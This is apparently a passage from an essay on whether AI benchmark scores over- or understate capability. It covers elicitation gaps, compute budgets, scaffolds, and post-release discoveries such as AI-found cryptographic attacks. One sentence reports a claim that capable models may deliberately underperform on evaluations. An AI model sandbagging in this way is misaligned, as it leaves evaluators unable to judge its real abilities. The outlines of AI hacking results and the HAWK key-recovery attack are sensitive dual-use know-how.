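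Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar pattern in newer models, using release dates in place of model size because companies rarely publish the size of their best systems. The data include eight academic benchmarks and four that imitate paid professional work or office-style tasks with tools. Across the 96 model configurations with complete scores, one factor explained 74.5% of the shared variation, and the four work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Summarizing each model in three numbers instead of one predicted its scores on a work benchmark slightly better, but this was also true of the academic benchmarks, and the advantage reversed with some prediction methods.

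So a score labelled "mathematics" or "professional work" probably reflects a model's general ability more than the named skill. That is a problem for anyone who wants to measure one skill, but it doesn't mean the scores are too high. If anything, it slightly weakens the objection to human exams, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as people do on cognitive tests. The average correlation between benchmarks in Zhu's data was 0.79. But correlations among benchmarks don't show whether high scores carry over to a hospital or an office. They also depend only on how models compare with one another, so they would be the same if every score were 20 points too high.

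### From "unproven" to "absent"

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from the review of 445 benchmarks. It argues that the lack of evidence for validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". It also urges scepticism towards claims that AI reasons in a nearly human way, partly because the companies that make such claims profit from them. The commercial motive is a good reason to ask for better evidence. But "largely useless" goes beyond the review, which found that many authors had not defended their tests, not that the tests had failed.

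Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible, because computers can only run mathematical models and no mathematics can adequately model the complex system that produces human intelligence. They say this system keeps changing in ways that its past behaviour does not reveal, so what a machine learns from past data may not hold in future. They reject the rising benchmark scores that opponents often cite, because a benchmark is a fixed sample of tasks and a high score cannot show how a model will perform when conditions change. They also invoke Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, and argue that rising scores largely show that "developers have become adept at optimizing for benchmarks".

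Suppose they are right about the benchmarks. How much should that lower our confidence that a model has an ability? The answer depends on how much more likely a model is to pass the test if it has the ability than if it lacks it:

$$\frac{P(\text{able}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{unable}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{able})}{P(\text{unable})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{able})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unable})}$$

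Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a model has an ability before we test it. If able models pass 90% of the time and unable ones 10% of the time, a pass raises our estimate to 79%. If we then learn that the test has so many shortcuts that unable models also pass 90% of the time, a pass is equally likely whether or not the model has the ability, so our estimate goes back to 30%. It should fall below 30% only if we see a result that is more likely when the model lacks the ability, such as a failure on a test that able models usually pass.

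However, if the original 30% rested on other tests with the same flaw, it should be lowered too. And if capable people searched hard for years for a convincing demonstration of the ability and never found one, that would be some evidence that the ability is absent.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that the flaws of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, do not show "that capability is absent". They also write that the audits of benchmarks weaken the case for general intelligence without providing a case against it. Their claim that general intelligence is impossible for AI therefore depends on the argument about complex systems, which bad benchmarks do not support.

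Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test and say that nobody should base final decisions on an unvalidated test. Their rule covers what to do when evidence is missing, so a hospital can follow it and refuse to buy a diagnostic model whose test hasn't been validated, without believing that the model is bad at diagnosis.

An invalid test can also hide an ability. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of benchmarks require answers in a structured format, which can itself be hard for a model. A model that solves a logic puzzle but breaks the formatting rules gets no credit for its reasoning. Complicated instructions can also lower scores, especially for weaker models, and a model can fail a reasoning test because it lacks background knowledge. Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting and knowledge separately, and letting models retry when only the format was wrong, which would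 raise some scores. Cronbach and Meehl noticed the same problem in tests of people. If students often misread the questions on a mathematics test, a low score no longer means they are bad at mathematics.

### Open problems as a test

In their essay, dated October 9, 2026, Landgrebe and Smith also predict that constantly renewed tests, with material held out of training, will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI reported that on October 18 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. The proof-checking program Lean has verified it. That month Anthropic announced that one of its models had found, without human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis,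 a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are.

Most objections to benchmarks do not apply to a computer-checked proof of an open problem. The models could not have memorised a proof that nobody had written, and a program that checks every logical step leaves little room for shortcuts. There is also no need to infer a hidden ability from a score. Cronbach and Meehl distinguish tests of a construct from work samples, where the tester cares about the performance itself, and a proof of an open problem is a work sample of mathematical research. Anyone who had concluded from the flaws of mathematics benchmarks that AI could not do original mathematics would have been wrong.

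Taken literally, the prediction about unfamiliar sequences has therefore failed. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a new proof recombines familiar techniques, and that mathematics has fixed rules, whereas their thesis is about open-ended surroundings that keep changing. The proofs do not settle that broader dispute or make any older model's inflated score more accurate. They also come from problems the models solved, so they do not show how often a model would solve a problem of similar difficulty.

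## The view that scores are too low: limits on effort, tools and compute

When a model proves an open problem, nobody can doubt that it was able to. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the tester may have explained the task badly, withheld a useful tool or stopped the run too soon. If the target is the model's best performance, the elicitation gap is

$$G = \max_{s} P(s) - P(s_0)$$

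Here $P(s)$ is the model's true success rate under set-up $s$, and $s_0$ is the set-up the tester chose. A set-up is a combination of prompt, tools, scaffold, extra training and budget. The maximum covers every set-up that someone could afford, including the tester's own, so $G$ can be zero but never negative. A score can therefore be too low, but it can be too high only because of luck, leaked answers or faulty graders.

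People who hold this view think scores are usually far below what AI systems can do. METR's tests of a new model take weeks, while users have months to improve their prompts and tools, and users keep finding abilities after release. If newer models make better use of extra computing time, tests with fixed budgets will understate ability by more with every release, and will therefore understate progress too.

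### Getting more out of the same model

Several changes could help a model fix a bug in a billing program. A better prompt might include an instruction to reproduce the fault before changing any code. With tools, the model can run the program instead of guessing what the code does, and with a better scaffold it can keep notes on ideas it has ruled out. A developer can train it further on examples of successful repairs. A longer run gives it time to test a fix and try another if it fails. The tester can also let it try ten times and keep a version that works.

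Repeated attempts help most when successes are rare. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Somebody also has to recognise the attempt that worked.

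*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) measures such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement by training a bigger model. If a web browser raises a model's score as much as five times the training compute would have, the gain is 5. The paper reviews published techniques of five kinds (tools, prompting, scaffolds, choosing among several solutions, and generating training data) and reports no new experiments. Most techniques had a gain above 5 and some above 20, while the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Groups that could never afford to train a leading model may therefore still be able to improve one.

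These gains can't simply be multiplied together, because different techniques help with different tasks. Published techniques also tend to be the ones that worked. The figures are from 2023, before developers had trained many of the same behaviors into the models.

### GPT-4 before and after further training

In 2024 METR measured how much a developer's training adds to a model's performance as an agent, and how much outside testers can add afterwards. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a misconfigured server or building a small web service. METR put the same simple scaffold around the raw version of GPT-4, which had only learned to continue text, and around two versions that OpenAI had trained further. The success rate was 5% for the raw model and 30% for the later of the two further-trained versions. That improvement was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo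 with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate agent.

METR's staff then tried to raise the success rate by improving the prompts, adding tools for browsing and editing files, and training a second model on nearly 9,000 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The rate went from 30% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Testing only the raw model would have missed most of what GPT-4 could do. But once OpenAI had trained it competently, months of outside work on scaffolds added little. METR gives reasons the numbers could be too high or too low. It chose some tasks because a GPT-4 Turbo agent could solve at least a few of them, which exaggerates differences between agents of about that strength. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. On the other hand, it could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted interface, and its tasks were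 not especially dangerous. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 less for dangerous tasks, which would leave more room for improvement on them.

It is also easy to lose performance by accident. Two ready-made open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, and by that point its agents had stopped improving. Recent agents often keep improving well beyond it.

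### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

The most thorough evidence on test-time compute comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. The models were three generations each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026.

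All the models used the same simple scaffold. When a model's context (the text it can take into account at once) became too full, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, they received feedback after each submission on whether it was correct or how many points it had earned, and in the other half they received none. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition.

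| Benchmark | Typical published budget, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
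| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

When the typical budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end. The two large gains are uncertain by 10 to 11 points in either direction, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 summary of this and related work, makes software performance look much more sensitive to token budget. It reports that performance rose by about 25% on the two software benchmarks from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam from 1 million to 5 million. These are presumably relative increases, since the total gain on Humanity's Last Exam in the paper was 12 points.

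The software figures differ mostly because they are measured from different starting budgets. Terminal-Bench sets a time limit for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, and McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into the token range in the table. The 1.3-point gain is measured from the longest limit. But the median limit is only 15 minutes, so a standard test probably stops many runs while more tokens would still help.

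Readers often cannot check this from published scores. McFadyen and colleagues catalogued 61 published sources for the seven benchmarks, and 42 of them did not give a token limit.

The other two benchmarks test hacking, and AISI had already run them with even larger budgets. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must exploit a weakness to find a hidden string of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On the capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. It warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million,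 enough to change a judgment about whether it is dangerous.

According to AISI, extra compute rarely changed results until late 2025, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. On the capture-the-flag exercises, newer models gain much more from each tenfold increase in tokens than older ones. The rank correlation between a model's release date and this gain was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.60 on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero on the other two benchmarks. The claim that newer models benefit more from compute is therefore well supported for hacking, but it is hard to judge for the other benchmarks with only six models on each.

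### Why a cap hits the longest tasks first

AISI compared the human working time for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve them. Longer tasks needed more tokens, roughly following a power law:

$$N(t) = c\,t^{\gamma}, \qquad t_{\max} = \left(\frac{B}{c}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of tokens needed for a task that takes a human time $t$, $c$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ is an exponent that AISI estimates at about 0.7 to 1.0. The second equation follows from the first and gives $t_{\max}$, the length of the longest task an agent can finish with a budget of $B$ tokens, however capable it is. The budget still allows a full attempt at short tasks. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours.

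The pattern has a lot of scatter, and it can only include tasks that some agent solved. AISI also illustrates it with a steeper increase than it supports, from millions of tokens for an hour-long task to billions for week-long work. With an exponent of at most 1, a 40-hour week should take at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour, so a few million would become perhaps a few hundred million.

A token cap cuts off long tasks, which shortens the measured time horizon. AISI uses the horizon at an 80% success rate. On its hacking tasks, the best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The power law implies that 20 times as many tokens would have lengthened the horizon at least 20-fold if the budget had been the only obstacle, but it grew sevenfold. So the small budget made the measured horizon much shorter, but the models also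 failed long tasks for other reasons.

The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Suppose an older model has a horizon of 15 minutes with the small budget and 30 minutes with the large one, while a new model has a horizon of 2 hours with the small budget and 14 hours with the large one. (The older model's figures are invented.) Between the two models, the horizon doubles three times with the small budget and 4.8 times with the large one, so progress appears 60% faster with the large budget.

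On hacking exercises, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that its fitted trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. One year of releases is a short record for a trend, and the exercises are narrow. Progress had sped up even at the smaller budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that in February 2026 the institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, and that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded that trend.

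Other estimates of hacking ability may have the same problem. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours with a budget of 2 million tokens.

### Where extra compute does not help

On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. A model that writes medical advice can't run it to see whether it works. McFadyen and colleagues also say that the tests may require knowledge the models lack, or that the scaffold or the grader may have been at fault.

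AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

A more serious objection is that McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, but did not change on SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit added 25 points when it was told whether each answer was correct, compared with 9 when it was not.

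A score that counts the best of ten answers is realistic if the user can tell which answers are right. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, and a mathematician with a proof checker can reject bad proofs automatically. But a patient who receives ten different diagnoses can't tell which is right. For the patient, the score is an overestimate, though it may be a fair measure of what the model can produce.

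Splitting a budget among separate attempts helps more on some benchmarks than on others. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models solved 42% of the questions when McFadyen and colleagues spent the whole budget on one run, and 61% when they divided it among ten runs and counted a question as solved if any run succeeded. On FrontierMath, the split added only 3 percentage points, because each attempt needs many tokens to make progress.

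Extra compute also becomes less effective as the budget grows. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. If that continued, repeating the gain from raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would take a budget of about a billion. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds a similar pattern on open-ended programming problems. It proves that if a model solves a problem many times independently and keeps the best result, its Elo rating (a measure of relative strength borrowed from chess) grows in proportion to the logarithm of the compute. Real agents improve no faster than this once they have had to summarise their context a few times. On one packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons. So a tester who only lengthens a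 single run may miss results that a model could reach in several medium-length runs.

Large budgets can be affordable despite diminishing returns. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $60 per 50 million tokens, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200, far less than an expert's wages for a week. But testers need many tasks and several runs of each, which multiplies the cost. AISI is therefore trying to predict high-budget performance from cheaper runs, and to find the smallest budget beyond which more tokens don't help a model complete harder tasks.

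### How much the scaffold matters

In some comparisons, changing the scaffold shifts a model's score by much more than the 2 to 4 points that papers often treat as a meaningful advance. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with the benchmark's standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. The paper also cites differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified.

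METR has drawn much criticism on this point. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an online forum post, argues that much of the recent improvement in real-world coding came from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR misses this improvement because it uses its own scaffold, which is almost certainly worse.

METR has tested this criticism, and the results do not support it. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Code and Codex with its two standard scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is the basic agent loop. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose and rate actions before one is carried out. When METR repeatedly resampled its data to allow for chance, Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%. METR then gave Opus 4.5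 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, and its time horizon barely changed.

The products may have done no better because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. METR's versions of the two products were also unpolished, and a model trained for Codex might have done better than GPT-5.

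With the same model, Claude Code added almost 10 points on SWE-bench Pro but nothing on METR's tasks. One possible reason is the limit on turns. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro caps runs at between 50 and 250 turns. If the leaderboard's standardised scaffold stopped Opus 4.5 early, part of the difference is due to run length rather than Claude Code's design.

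Controlled experiments have similar complications. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research tasks that involve browsing and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. This 28-point gap, the largest in the experiment, is probably an overestimate. The figures leave out runs that crashed because of a software fault, which mostly affected the more elaborate scaffolds. The gap was 14 points when those runs were counted as failures, and close to that when Starace used only questions that every combination of model and scaffold had completed. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so comparisons with it combine the effects of scaffold and tools.

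Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for Anthropic's three models on the easier tasks, excluding crashed runs, but not on the harder ones. GPT-5.5's score, however, varied by only about 6 points on the harder tasks. All the models ran with their reasoning mode off, so the results may not carry over to normal use.

Small tests can make scaffold effects look larger than they are. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points on a customer-service benchmark. But the test had 15 tasks, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same configuration moved its score by 13 points.

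On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold seems to make only a modest difference for Anthropic's stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey, reports scores between 73.2% and 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 with three scaffolds, and some of that spread may come from the difference between the two models. By comparison, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in one scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. However, Starace cites an earlier study in which better elicitation alone raised the score of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33% to 62.2% on the same benchmark.

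The choice of scaffold can also change which model scores highest. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, where 1 means perfect consistency. Consistency was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58. On benchmarks like OnlineMind2Web, a company that chooses a model from a single leaderboard could easily choose the wrong one for its own scaffold.

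### Whether the gap is closing

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning has already closed much of the elicitation gap. It has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour led to success, so the model learns for itself to plan, check its work and use tools, which leaves a tester less to add. These researchers accept that a very large budget can still raise performance, but expect the next generation of models to do the same work on a much smaller budget.

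Others think the gap persists because developers move on to the next model before they have properly studied the current one. Each year people have learned to get more out of models. On this view, nobody being able to name an undiscovered ability in today's models is weak evidence that there is none, since nobody could have named the earlier abilities before they were discovered either.

For ordinary coding tasks, the evidence favours the first group. OpenAI's training improved GPT-4 far more than METR's scaffolds did, and METR's plain scaffolds now match commercial products. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from parallel attempts on all five benchmarks where they measured this. Sometimes the newer models gained nothing, because one long run already used the budget well.

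For long tasks, the gap between what models score at a fixed compute budget and what they can do seems to be growing. Models trained to correct their mistakes gain more from long runs, so a budget that was generous for a 2024 model can be far too small for a 2026 one. The two sides of the debate are partly discussing different factors. Clever prompts and scaffolds matter less than they did, while the compute budget matters more, at least in hacking and advanced mathematics.

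Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the result, and developers have commercial reasons to concentrate on coding. The elicitation gap may therefore be larger for office work with vague goals, and for dangerous skills that companies avoid training, than it is on software benchmarks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that capable models may deliberately hold back on evaluations, which a larger budget would not necessarily correct. Nobody has published measurements comparable to AISI's for most of these areas, so the size of the gap there is largely a guess.

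## The view that scores are too low: abilities discovered after release

Where nobody has measured the elicitation gap, the evidence that scores are too low comes mostly from people getting an existing model to do something that its first tests gave no sign of. Such a discovery is evidence against the tests only if the model has stayed the same. The later success may also owe a lot to new software or a human expert.

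### Two early surprises

In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had been selling access to for about two months, on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The model solved 10.4% of them when asked for the answer directly, and 40.7% when the researchers put the words "Let's think step by step" before its answer.

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so a model that must answer immediately can do little arithmetic first. Writing out the steps gives it more computation and somewhere to keep intermediate results. The words added to the prompt contain no mathematics, so the ability must already have been in the model. Earlier that year, Jason Wei and colleagues had achieved a similar effect by showing models worked examples. This helped only very large models, which fits this explanation. Developers now train models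 to reason this way unprompted, so testers no longer need to know to ask for it.

The second case comes from computer security. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, which includes tests of finding and exploiting memory errors in small programs. Scores were low, and Meta concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence in their present state. Within months, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, re-ran two of the tests. Meta had shown the model a whole source file and demanded a reply containing nothing but the answer, so the model could not reason in writing, run the program or correct a near miss. Project Zero's system, Naptime, gave it a code browser, Python, a debugger and up to 16 steps per attempt. These are the scores for GPT-4 Turbo, where 1 is a perfect score:

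| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| The same, without an easy shortcut | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Meta had reported a score of 0.05 on the buffer overflow test. Glazunov and Brand got 0.02 with Meta's own prompt, so the model had not improved in the meantime, and nearly all of the gain came from giving it tools and letting it reason at length.

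The memory corruption result exaggerates Naptime's contribution. Meta had reported a score of 0.16, and 80% of the rise in single attempts came from software that Glazunov and Brand added to detect crashes more reliably, not from Naptime. They also found that many of the test programs were far too easy because they crashed on any character that wasn't a letter or digit. Removing that shortcut cut Naptime's best score from 0.76 to 0.55. The original test therefore understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do, but the first corrected score overstated it.

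Small details of the prompt mattered too. Meta's prompt didn't tell the model that the program had a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find one and exploit it, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They still thought the tools had to improve substantially before they could help working security researchers much. Willison reports in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that later in 2024, a successor system built around Gemini 1.5 Pro found an unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, in time for it to be fixed before release.

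### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, largely because of its hacking skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model covers three sets of hacking tests: Cybench, CyberGym and one based on the Firefox browser. Cybench includes puzzles with deliberately weakened cryptography, but none of the tests requires a new attack on a real cryptographic scheme.

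The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives an outside assessment from the same month. The model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag exercises and completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack involving industrial equipment. A month later, the institute reported 6 successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones and 3 in 10 at Cooling Tower (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

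AISI had retested a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in training, so this was not the discovery of a hidden ability in the same model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early benchmark results came from an internal version much weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received in April. Those results therefore understated the released model's abilities.

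The attack on HAWK is a better candidate. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way for a recipient to check who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos Preview found and verified a much faster attack in about 60 hours, and the usage cost roughly $100,000. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, two to three months after announcing the model, and published the attack on 28 July.

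HAWK's secret key is a matrix, $B$, and its public key is $Q = B^*B$, where $B^*$ is the conjugate transpose of $B$. An attacker sees only $Q$ and needs $B$ or an equivalent matrix. The number system that HAWK uses has a symmetry, $\tau$, which leaves its arithmetic intact. The attack uses $\tau$ to define

$$V = B^{-1}\,\tau(B)$$

Although $V$ depends on the secret key, it satisfies equations that an attacker can write down from $Q$ alone. Straznickas and Weis prove in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that the solutions form a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) and that $V$ is one of its shortest vectors. The attacker computes the lattice, searches it for short vectors, and works back from $V$ to a key that can forge signatures. The search still takes exponential time, but it covers roughly half as many dimensions as before.

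For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a target for attacks, the expected work fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ operations. The Hacker News (2026) gives the running time as about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Anthropic describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, which slightly overstates the reduction. For the two full-size versions, the estimated work fell from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$ and from $2^{288}$ to $2^{182}$, a loss of 28% and 37% of the bits of security, and both remain impractical to attack. But restoring the lost security would have required larger keys, which would have made the scheme uncompetitive, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published.

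The April tests didn't measure cryptanalysis, so they didn't give Mythos Preview a low score for it. A reader would underestimate the model by taking the system card as a full list of what it could do to computer security. Anthropic also doesn't say which checkpoint found the attack, so the model may have changed here as well.

Anthropic's second result is closer to a pure failure of elicitation. A researcher asked Mythos Preview to improve the best attacks on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The first runs ended with the model insisting that there was nothing to find, and a tester who stopped there would have recorded a failure. The researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems because they think they're impossible, and later sent a few more messages like "we want proper research". Three days after the last of these, the model came up with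 the central idea for an attack that Anthropic estimates is 200 to 800 times faster. Anthropic projected that speed-up from measurements of the attack's parts, because the whole attack is far too slow to run.

### A released model and an old conjecture

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a question from 1939 about when one set of polynomials can undo another, by finding a counterexample that other people could check by direct calculation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 is dated 9 June, so the discovery came three to seven weeks after the first published assessment. A benchmark with an answer key could not have included the question, because nobody knew the answer.

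Specialists outside the AI companies have also been surprised. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes an attack that came out of Saarinen's experiments with AI. It works on certain forms of McEliece, an encryption scheme from 1978, and recovered five secret keys from a prize competition that had closed in 2024, three of them in under seven minutes on a laptop. These keys had unusual parameters, and the attack does not threaten the standardised version of McEliece.

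### Model, system or expert

| Later result | Delay | Same model? | What had been added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step answers on GSM8K | About 2 months | Yes | A short phrase in the prompt |
| Naptime's scores | A few months | Yes | Tools, reasoning, repeated attempts, better crash detection |
| Completing Cooling Tower | About 1 month | No | A newer checkpoint |
| The attack on HAWK | 2 to 3 months | Unclear | Cooperating agents, a large budget, published research |
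| The Jacobian counterexample | 3 to 7 weeks | Same name | Not stated in Anthropic's July account |

Only the first row is a clear case of an ability that was already in the model. Naptime's debugger gave GPT-4 Turbo the contents of the program's memory, which the bare model could only guess, so the perfect score measures the model and debugger together. Hackers can attach a debugger too, so this distinction matters little to somebody worried about them. It matters more when comparing two models, because a weak model with a debugger may beat a strong one without.

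The HAWK attack is the hardest to assign. Anthropic's set-up ran several copies of the model that could message one another, which may have been essential, because one copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The human operator knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. The expertise came from the literature instead. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already proved in *HAWK* that anyone who knew a suitable symmetry of the lattice could halve the scheme's security, but they did not know how to find one from the public key.

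HAWK's designers think most of the work had been done by then. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says only a modest step was missing, and Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says finding the right direction is harder than taking the final step. A human researcher reached similar results later that week. The attack is therefore limited evidence of originality. But it is no less surprising relative to the April tests, since van Gent and Pulles had published in 2025 and any tester could have given the model their paper. Many experts had also read that paper without taking the missing step.

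A comparison could settle some of the question of whether the model or the system around it deserves the credit. It would be mainly the system if an older model also found the attack in the same set-up, with the same papers and budget, and mainly the model if Mythos Preview found it alone in a plain scaffold. Anthropic's account includes neither run. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with five models attacking 191 cryptographic targets through off-the-shelf agents on modest budgets. Mythos 5 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 independently found an unreported way to recover the secret key of an encryption scheme called SpoC, so new attacks on real schemes evidently don't always need an elaborate system.

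### Why discovery continues after release

The simplest reason is that users far outnumber testers. If one person in 10,000 would discover a certain way of using a model, a team of 20 testers has a 0.2% chance of including such a person, while a million users will include about a hundred. According to The Decoder, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, has used cases like Naptime to argue that evaluators should supplement benchmarks with open competitions, where many teams try to get the most out of a model.

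Some of those users also know things the testers don't. In June 2026 four cryptographers proposed a different attack on HAWK that would have broken it completely if several unproven assumptions held. Saarinen spent about two days and a few hundred prompts implementing it with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that one of the assumptions almost certainly fails. He directed the work in small steps and checked each one, and he says nobody can reliably get anything very advanced from a single prompt. A general tester with the same two models would not have known which assumption to suspect. The result depended partly on his knowledge, although he might not have reached it in two days without the models.

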